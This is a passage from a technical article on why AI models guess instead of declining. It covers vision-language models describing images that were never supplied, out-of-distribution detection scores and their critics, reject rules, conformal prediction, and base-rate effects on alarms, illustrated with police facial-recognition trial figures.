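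"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average score is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The paper recommends that established tests adopt this rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence compared with all the others.

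Kalai and colleagues base their argument on incentives; they did not retrain a model under the new rule to measure how much less it hallucinated. They also concede that "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories that treat small and large errors alike, and that a model with a search engine still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider that impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the use. The builder of a missile-warning system wouldn't have this problem because they know the use and, roughly, the harm.

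The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) created the AA-Omniscience test on similar reasoning. It contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers. When the firm introduced the test, all but three models were more likely to answer its difficult questions wrongly than correctly. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

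In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 92% for an older OpenAI model and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so the rate can change greatly between models from the same developer.

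A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily make a model's answers less reliable. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, while another answers 300 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest. The first gives 177 wrong answers and the second 77, yet about 80% of each model's answers are right. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in one set of standings from Artificial Analysis.

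All of these figures concern facts that a model recalls from training. A model that rarely produces a false date might still report a gun in a photograph that contains none, and AA-Omniscience does not test for this error because it includes no photographs.

### Descriptions of images that were never attached

A direct test is to ask a model about an image without providing one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 such questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, number plates, satellite views and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions to leading models of late 2025, among them GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

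The models often gave very specific answers about images they had not received. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with the appropriate anatomical detail. Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a mirage, to distinguish it from the more familiar error of adding a false detail when describing an image that the model did receive.

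The study used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted every other answer as a mirage. The mirage rate may therefore include some answers that didn't describe anything. All of the models now have successors, which could do better, though in this study some newer versions had higher rates than older ones.

The researchers then added an instruction like those developers commonly use in testing: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models now described the absent image more often, 90% to 100% of the time, apparently because the instruction implied that there was one. The companies' chat apps produced mirages less often than their programming interfaces, until the researchers added a line giving the number of attachments as one. This is worrying for automated detection systems, which use programming interfaces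 and send the same instructions each time. If the software adds an attachment count before checking that the upload worked, it recreates the worst conditions in the study.

The medical results suggest that a mirage would often be a false alarm. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of image that they had not supplied: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a skin mole and a tissue slide. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common diagnoses.

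These results come from a single model that was told there was one attachment and asked for a diagnosis, so the proportions wouldn't apply to a hospital. But a false positive could arise there in the same way. If a scan fails to upload and the software sends the question anyway, the model could return a finding of cancer that looks like any other report.

### High scores without the pictures

Standard tests of image understanding did little to expose this. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six widely used tests, first with the images and then without them, without telling the models that the images were gone. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On individual tests they kept between 60% and 99%, with medical tests towards the top of that range.

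Some of that is luck. One of the tests, on radiology images, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would get about half of them right. But luck can't explain the results on ReXVQA, the largest set of test questions about chest X-rays. Researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the set's practice questions with the images removed. On questions it had not trained on, it beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the wording of the questions gave away many of the answers. It is weak evidence about who reads X-rays better, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

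When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three tests they tried than when it had answered as though the image were there. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, its accuracy fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. The researchers infer that the model works in two different ways, and that answering as if it had an image lets it use patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They couldn't confirm this because they had no access to the model's internal workings.

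Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left only about a quarter of the questions. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set. The drop exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the filter also removed questions that the models could have answered properly from the image. Asadi and colleagues claim only that the usual scores can't show how much models use images, not that models never use them.

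### Why a model can ignore its image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. As with classifiers, the training penalty is −log p for the correct answer's probability p. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average penalties is:

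L_text − L_image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image V reveals about the answer A to someone who already knows the question Q. Suppose the training data contains many X-rays with the question "Is there a fracture?", and the answer is yes in 95% of cases. A model that ignored the X-rays and always gave "yes" a probability of 95% would have an average penalty only 0.29 bits per question higher than a model that read them perfectly. If half the answers were yes, the difference between ignoring the X-rays and reading them perfectly would be at least 1 bit. The more predictable the answers are from the questions, the less training pushes the model to use the images.

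Ordinary training data also contains no examples with missing or mismatched images, so training does not penalise confident answers in those cases. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it had filled in the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why the model reports serious diseases too often. A model trained on bag scans collected mostly because they showed weapons could likewise lean towards reporting weapons.

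The same thing could happen when a model is given an image but doesn't use it, though this is harder to detect because the answer looks normal. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of it inside two open models, whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. They classed an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same one without the image, and as grounded if the model instead responded that it couldn't answer. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal numbers, to tell the two groups apart.

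On radiology questions, probes of the main stream of calculations were 75% accurate for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the answers was about 60% accurate. When the probes instead used how adding the image changed the models' internal numbers, accuracy rose to 97% and 96%. This increase is less surprising because the researchers had defined the two groups by comparing answers with and without the image.

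The signal was weaker on two other tests whose questions contain more clues. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the wording alone and another in which it builds something like a false image internally and answers from that. Removing giveaway wording from the training data would help only with the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's internal numbers to see whether the answers changed.

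Retraining can reduce mirages considerably. Ahmed and colleagues took ten open models and first trained the connection between image and text to distinguish the correct image for a question from wrong ones. They then presented each training question with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same general kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The correct response to the last three was to decline. On the test set, the models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of black or wrong images before retraining, and to between 3% and 18% afterwards. Training a model only to refuse more often did not produce this improvement. This suggests that rewarding "I don't know" may not be enough unless the model also learns to detect when its evidence is missing.

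Mirages on black images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. In a security system, the equivalent would be a camera feed frozen on yesterday's corridor. Wrong images were hard for people too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 black images, so the remaining mirage rate is uncertain.

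The retrained models also declined to answer some questions about good images. Four versions of one model, trained identically except for their random starting points, wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of these questions.

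## Recognising unusual inputs and declining to answer

Retraining can teach a model to decline, but there is a cheaper method that leaves the trained model unchanged. Software calculates a second score for each input, which estimates how closely it resembles the training data, and passes unfamiliar inputs to a person. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It usually works like this:

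1. The classifier processes the input and produces a label and a confidence as usual.
2. A formula turns the classifier's outputs or internal numbers into a familiarity score, S(x), which should be high for inputs like the training data and low for others.
3. The software compares S(x) with a cut-off, λ.
4. If S(x) is at least λ, the system uses the label. Otherwise it abstains and refers the input to a person.

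Developers generally can't choose the threshold λ by looking at unusual inputs, because they don't know which ones will turn up. They often set it so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

### Three familiarity scores

The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's own confidence, or maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max p_k

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using a network's confidence as a baseline method for recognising unusual inputs. Confidence can work for this purpose even though it is often high for no good reason, because it only has to be lower for unusual inputs than for familiar ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The network was still more confident in a randomly chosen real digit than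 in a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

Softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps it:

S(x) = log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Energy is the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs have low energy. Raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 and of −4, −8 and −9 both gave "handgun" 97.6%, but the quantity is 6.02 for the first set and −3.98 for the second. Training raises the correct class's raw score on the training images, so a low value suggests that the image fits none of the classes. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the quantity was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second.

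Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked one step earlier in the network. Just before a classifier calculates its raw scores, it has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features, f(x). Lee and colleagues averaged the features of the training images in each class c to get μ_c. They also calculated a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each feature varies within the classes and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to the nearest class average is:

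D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The familiarity score is −D(x). The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. With a single feature, D(x) is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest average.

The invented missile-warning satellite shows how the three scores can differ. Its classifier used only brightness, b, with a raw score of 3b − 6 for "launch" and 0 for "background". Suppose launches have an average brightness of 3 and background has an average of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.4.

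| Reading | Brightness | Maximum softmax probability | Energy formula | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical background | 1 | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0 |
| Midway | 2 | 50% | 0.69 | 6.25 |
| Typical launch | 3 | 95.3% | 3.05 | 0 |
| Glint of sunlight | 6 | 99.9994% | 12.00 | 56.25 |

The glint is the most familiar of the four readings by the first two scores. The energy formula fails here because the raw score for "launch" keeps rising with brightness. The Mahalanobis distance does flag the glint. The brightest launch on record, with a brightness of 4, has a squared distance of 6.25, so a system with a cut-off of 10 would accept every recorded launch and refer the glint to a person.

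Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that the Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of features and that all the clouds have a similar shape. Features in a deep network may not fit these assumptions. One alternative measures the distance to the nearest stored training examples, which avoids the assumptions but requires storing and searching a large set of examples.

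### Measuring the scores

Researchers mostly use two measures of how well a system separates familiar inputs from unusual ones. The AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unusual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The other measure, usually called FPR95 (FPR stands for "false positive rate"), is the share of unusual inputs that pass when the cut-off is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. A "false positive" here is an unusual input accepted as familiar, which is different from a false alarm.

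AUROC and the share of unusual inputs let through can rank methods differently. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, 35.6% passed using the energy score and 48.5% using confidence, yet confidence had the slightly better AUROC, 0.919 against 0.910. The operator of a detection system has to fix a cut-off, so the share let through matters more. Here, more than a third of the unusual images passed even with an AUROC of 0.91.

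Across six collections of unusual images, the energy score reduced the average share let through from 51.0% to 33.0%. Lee and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of house numbers. Confidence let through 67.5% of them, and the plain Mahalanobis score let through 45.5%. Measuring the Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network and slightly altering each image before scoring it reduced the share to 3.6%.

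Researchers call an input "far" when it looks nothing like the training data, such as a house number shown to a model trained on animals and vehicles. "Near" inputs are harder to detect because they resemble a familiar class, as a hairdryer resembles a handgun.

### The case against the scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula will not fix this. They first presented the argument as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Confidence and energy measure how sure the model is about which label to assign, while the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the input's features are atypical. An input can come from a different source even when the model is sure of its label and its features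 are typical.

Their simplest demonstration used a network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur or four legs are enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, so training did not require the network to learn how a cat differs from a dog.

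Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the error no formula could remove. They extracted the features of familiar and unusual images from four networks trained on ImageNet. They then trained a simple linear classifier, which they called an oracle, to separate the two groups, and tested it on images they had held back. Training on examples of the unusual images gives the oracle an unfair advantage, so if it still can't separate the groups, the features probably don't contain the necessary information. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score the irreducible error. This is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

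On difficult images the oracle was clearly imperfect, and the Mahalanobis score did worse. Much of the gap between them came from features that were irrelevant to the task and added noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the unusual images to find those combinations, and the best combinations for one collection made detection worse on others.

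Scores based on uncertainty can also flag familiar images as unusual. An ImageNet photograph may contain several objects with their own classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. The classifier's uncertainty about the label is then justified, even though the photograph is familiar. These scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when used to tell such photographs apart from unusual ones. Across 14 models, they failed to flag more than 60% of unusual images on average.

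### Ensembles, outliers and bigger models

One common remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues object that the disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With enough familiar images, they argue, the networks would all agree, but unusual images would still exist. Using images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, they tested a related method that estimates how uncertain a network's final weights are. As they added familiar training images, the method got worse at detecting unusual ones, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

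Another remedy, outlier training, works like the training with noise described earlier but uses photographs of unusual things. Liu and colleagues tried a version of this with the energy score, and the average share of unusual images let through fell to 3.3%. Li and colleagues found that outlier training improved detection on most of their tests. But it didn't help with handwritten digits, which are very different from the outliers they trained on, and it reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. That loss of accuracy matters for a detection system, which must also cope with fog, dirt on the lens and new cameras.

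Li and colleagues also tried a separate class for unusual inputs. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, since they resemble cups. It often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Estimating how common each kind of input is, the p(x) that classifiers never calculate, can also fail to identify unusual inputs, although it looks more principled. Li and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional example in which familiar readings cluster around 0 and unusual ones around 2. An accurate model of the familiar readings gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, although 2 is far more likely to be unusual. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would separate the groups better, because the probability it assigns falls steadily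 as readings increase. Whether a reading is unusual depends on how likely it is under the unusual source compared with the familiar one, and nobody can calculate that without knowing something about the unusual source.

Performance improved only slowly with model size. Even the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on a huge number of internet images, had an irreducible error above 5% on a difficult set of unusual photographs. The best available score also did worse than the oracle at every size.

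The strongest reply from people who build these scores is that the three-class network confused dogs with cats because its training was so narrow. A model pretrained on a vast range of images is more likely to have learned features that distinguish dogs from cats, whatever classes it later has to recognise. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this idea in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, though not as a direct answer to Li and colleagues. They left pretrained models unchanged and fitted a score to the features of familiar inputs without using any labels. They reached an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection and the rather similar CIFAR-10 as the unusual one. As the models improved, the choice between two very different scores mattered less. The check is also fast, adding 5.4 milliseconds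 per input on one language model.

Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining helps. The disagreement is over whether it helps enough. A test from September 2026 suggests that it doesn't yet for close look-alikes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 pictures within ImageNet's own test set that belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". The best supervised combination of model and score used a very large pretrained model from the same family as Barkley and colleagues' model, and it still let through 64.4% of these pictures. No combination let through less than 51%. The test is deliberately severe, since people had once accepted these pictures as members of the wrong classes. A hairdryer that a guard could recognise at a glance should be easier to reject.

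Some bad results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unusual images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still supports Li and colleagues' broader argument, because it found a similar gap between oracles and practical scores.

The difficulty extends beyond photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested such scores on models that predict the properties of materials and found that the scores performed close to chance. Using them to decide when to abstain achieved at most 37% of the improvement over random abstention that an oracle would have achieved.

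### Accuracy is a poor guide

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether the most accurate classifiers are also the best at recognising unusual inputs. The study used 56 versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. All had the same design and learned from ImageNet, but they had been trained in different ways. Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 familiarity scores to each version, using eight collections of unusual images.

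Among models no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting unusual images, with a correlation of 0.38. Many of these models had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), and across all models it was practically zero. Some training methods that raise accuracy blend images together or paste pieces of one into another. These methods appear to squeeze the features into a smaller space, so that those of familiar and unusual images overlap more.

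No score was best for every model. The combination of model and score explained 21% of the variation in results, more than either did alone. Several of the highest-ranked scores worked best on the original ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop and test them. A published result for a score is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a different classifier. Krumpl and colleagues deliberately studied one network design, but a smaller check on vision transformers supported their main findings.

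They also found that a score can be good at recognising unusual inputs without being good at recognising mistakes. A score called GRAM, which is based on statistical patterns across many layers, separated familiar from unusual images with an AUROC of 0.90, whether or not the model had classified the familiar images correctly. But it was no better than chance (0.50) at separating the model's right answers on familiar images from its wrong ones. Maximum softmax probability, the model's confidence in its top answer, was fairly good at this, with an AUROC of 0.85. When it was used to separate familiar from unusual images, its AUROC fell from 0.91 for familiar images that the model got right to 0.68 for those it got wrong.

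This suggests using two scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the critics above, bases its evaluation on this idea. It gives the example of a fire detector, which must ignore fog and steam but should also recognise when it is unsure about real smoke. Under the paper's rule, a system accepts an answer only if the input's familiarity passes one cut-off and the classifier's confidence passes another.

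They graded systems by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, confidence alone scored 67.4 when the unusual images resembled familiar ones and 57.0 when they did not. Adding the best second score raised these to 67.7 and 59.2, so it helped very little with the similar images. Even these gains overstate the benefit, because they chose the best pair of cut-offs with hindsight, so adding a score could never lower F1.

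A fairer experiment set the cut-offs using one kind of unusual image, CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested them on another, handwritten digits. Two scores together reached an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone. With cut-offs chosen on the digits themselves, two scores would have reached 31.9. A developer who had prepared for the wrong kind of unusual image would therefore have missed more than half of the possible improvement.

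### Chow's reject rule

Once a system has a score, it needs a rule for when to decline. The classic one comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs C_e, a referral costs C_r and a correct answer costs nothing. If the classifier's best label has probability p of being correct, answering costs (1 − p) × C_e on average. The system should answer only if this is no more than C_r, which means:

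p ≥ 1 − C_r / C_e

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is at least 90%. This rule minimises the average harm from errors and referrals, provided the probabilities are accurate.

The classifier's probabilities are badly wrong for the glint of sunlight. Suppose a false launch warning does 1,000 times as much harm as a referral, so the cut-off is 99.9%. The classifier gives the glint a 99.9994% chance of being a launch, which leaves a 0.0006% chance of error. Under the rule, the expected harm of answering is therefore 0.000006 × 1,000, or 0.006 times the harm of a referral, so the system sends the warning.

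Raising the cut-off doesn't help. The brightest launch on record gets only 99.75% confidence, and a completely dark patch of background gets no more. A cut-off of 99.9% would refer every familiar reading to a person and answer automatically only for the glint. Chow's rule would refer the glint only if an error were treated as about 163,000 times as bad as a referral. A Mahalanobis check before Chow's rule would stop the glint, but only because the glint is unusual in the one feature that the classifier measures, and such a check might not catch a hairdryer with the outline of a handgun.

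Selective classification applies the same idea without requiring anyone to assign a numerical penalty to errors. The developer ranks test inputs by the classifier's confidence and refers those with the lowest confidence. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system still answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong, and 70 of those errors are among the 200 images with the lowest confidence. Referring those 200 leaves 30 errors in 800 answers, so coverage falls to 80% and selective risk falls from 10% to 3.75%.

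The developer can choose a cut-off that gives an acceptable risk, but that risk estimate holds only for inputs like the test images. If 50 hairdryers also arrive and all get confident answers, the system gives 80 wrong answers out of 850. The risk rises to 9.4%, but a developer who tests only on familiar images would still report 3.75%. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore count accepted unusual inputs as errors.

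### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee without assuming that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The system reports a set of possible labels, and the set contains the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. A common version works as follows:

1. The developer takes n labelled examples that were not used in training and calculates 1 − p for each, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
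2. The developer sorts these numbers and finds the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, the system reports every label for which 1 − p is no greater than q.

With 99 examples, q is the 90th smallest number. If q is 0.6, the system reports every label with a probability of at least 40%. A bag with 55% for "handgun", 42% for "phone" and 3% for "umbrella" gets the set {handgun, phone}. Because the set contains more than one label, the system can refer the bag to a person.

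If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its value of 1 − p is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. This holds even if the classifier is poor, although the sets will be larger.

The proof depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the examples and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this, but an unusual input breaks it. A hairdryer that gets 98% for "handgun" produces the set {handgun}, which looks like a clear and guaranteed answer although "hairdryer" isn't one of the scanner's possible labels. The influx of hairdryers that cut the calibrated scanner's accuracy from 90% to 63% would reduce the share of sets containing the correct label by the same amount.

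The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, the sets could be wrong for every bag with a weapon and still be right for 99% of bags. Developers can calculate a separate q for each class to prevent this, but they need enough examples of the rare class.

The same method can set the cut-off for a familiarity score and guarantee that the system refers no more than 5% of familiar inputs on average. This limits unnecessary referrals but not the number of unusual inputs that get through, which depends on inputs nobody has collected yet.

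### What abstaining costs

A cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar inputs unnecessarily refers one in twenty of them. Suppose a scanner processes 10,000 familiar bags and 20 unusual ones a day. It would refer 500 of the familiar bags. If it let through 64% of the unusual ones, as the best supervised combination did in Rozumnyi and colleagues' severe test, it would catch about seven. Staff would check roughly 70 familiar bags for each unusual one they found, and 13 unusual bags would still get through. A looser cut-off would refer fewer familiar bags but let more unusual ones through.

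The system makes fewer unnecessary referrals if it checks familiarity only when it is about to raise an alarm. The scanner described at the start raised 189 alarms per 10,000 bags. If those alarms failed the check as often as other familiar inputs do, only about nine would be referred unnecessarily. Used this way, however, the check would not catch weapons that the classifier had missed.

A referral also takes time, and an unusual input may be dangerous. A 3D-printed pistol may be as unfamiliar to the classifier as a hairdryer, so the system can't ignore whatever it doesn't recognise. In missile warning, a real attack might involve a new type of missile, and a referral would take a few minutes from the time left to decide.

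Abstaining works best when most errors come from familiar inputs that are hard to read. Machines that sort mail or read cheques have long passed unclear handwriting to a clerk, who can usually read it in seconds. In such cases, a system's confidence is a good guide to whether its answer is right. For Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit reader, which misread 1.7% of test images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97.

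A familiarity check can work well for inputs that are very different from anything in the training data, such as the black images that retrained vision-language models learned to reject. It is therefore a sensible way to catch a dead camera or a feed from the wrong kind of sensor, but it gives much less protection against false alarms from harmless objects that closely resemble the target.

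## Why most alarms for rare events are false

A detector can be right about nearly every input and still produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. Harmless inputs may outnumber real targets by millions to one, so even a tiny error rate on them can produce more false alarms than true ones.

### Bayes' rule

The predictive value of an alarm depends on the base rate b, the false positive rate f and the detection rate d, which is the share of real targets that set off an alarm. Bayes' rule combines them:

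P(real | alarm) = (d × b) / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

The top line is the share of all inputs that are real targets and set off an alarm. The bottom line adds the share that are harmless but set one off. For the bag scanner described earlier, with b at 1%, d at 90% and f at 1%, the rule gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or 48%, as before.

Now imagine a missile-warning system that takes one reading a minute, or 525,600 a year. It has a false positive rate of one in a million and catches 99% of attacks. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that an attack would show up in a single reading.

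1. The system produces 525,600 × 0.000001 = 0.53 false alarms a year on average, or about one every two years.
2. It produces 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 real alarms a year, or about one every 1,010 years.
3. The predictive value is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.5256) = 0.0019, so about one alarm in 530 is real.

The alarm is still strong evidence. Before a reading, the odds of an attack in that minute are about 1 to 526 million. An alarm multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 990,000. This raises them to 1 to 531, so an officer should still expect the alarm to be false.

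Catching every attack would barely help, since only one alarm in 527 would then be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.00099 / 525,600, or about 2 in a billion, which is about one false alarm every thousand years. Showing that a system had achieved that rate would also be difficult.

The base rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because there is no record of nuclear attacks from which to estimate it. It also changes with events. Suppose that during an international crisis the chance of an attack is 1% in one week. The system takes 10,080 readings that week, so the expected number of false alarms is 0.0101 and the expected number of real ones is 0.0099. An alarm would almost certainly be false in a normal week, but in this one it is about as likely to be real as false.

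### Police watchlists

Most alarms from live facial recognition used by police are now correct, because its targets are much more common. The system compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a watchlist and alerts officers to close matches.

In a trial from June to October 2026, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces at 43 locations. According to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system generated 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, which leaves 283 correct ones. Both measures follow from these counts:

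- The false positive rate was 9 / 1,380,882, or 0.00065%, which is about one face in 153,000.
- The predictive value was 283 / 292, or 96.9%.

The police published the first figure as evidence of high accuracy. The second figure was also high because at least one face in 4,900 belonged to someone on the watchlist, so people on the list were about 30 times as common in the crowd as false alerts.

Bill Rowlings, who heads the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia, rejects the police's figure. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports his argument that the errors should be compared with arrests that end in conviction. If courts convicted only half of the 122 people arrested, he would put the error rate at 50%. Rowlings has a point that the number of faces scanned makes the errors look tiny, but a conviction rate measures whether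 the police had a good case, and a camera can correctly recognise someone whom a court later acquits. An officer responding to an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which was 3.1% in this trial.

That figure relies on the police's own judgement of which alerts were incorrect. The trial results also don't include how many people on the list walked past unnoticed, so nobody can calculate the detection rate from them.

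The same confusion between measures appears in Britain. The British Transport Police wrote in a guide to their own trial that in London "approximately 1 in 230,000 recognitions" had been incorrect. The figure makes sense only as a share of faces scanned, because London's police have had just a few thousand alerts a year, but the wording suggests that one alert in 230,000 was wrong.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every London deployment from 6 January to 16 October. Its rows add up to about 4.65 million faces and 2,878 alerts, 17 of them false. Even if the few dozen alerts that officers left unconfirmed were also wrong, more than 97% of the alerts would have been right. The cameras produced about one correct alert for every 1,600 faces, though a lawyer for the force had told the High Court that finding wanted people in London was like looking for "stray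 needles" in a haystack, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*.

Two other London trials, both using software from NEC, come close to a controlled comparison. In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and buildings for six months. They scanned 470,000 faces, with one false alert and 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The British Transport Police ran their trial at railway stations. Liang's (2026) *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that they spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, and that the system's only alert was false.

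| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | False positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 283 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 96.9% |
| London, 2026 | about 4.65 million | up to 2,861 | 17 | 1 in 274,000 | up to 99.4% |
| Croydon cameras | 470,000 | at least 173 | 1 | 1 in 470,000 | at least 99.4% |
| London stations | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 0% |

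The Croydon row assumes that each arrest followed a correct alert, and some of its deployments also appear in the London total. One alert is too few to estimate a predictive value precisely. Still, the Croydon and station trials had almost the same false positive rate but opposite results. A likely reason is that the British Transport Police limited their watchlist to people of interest to their own force, few of whom may have passed the cameras.

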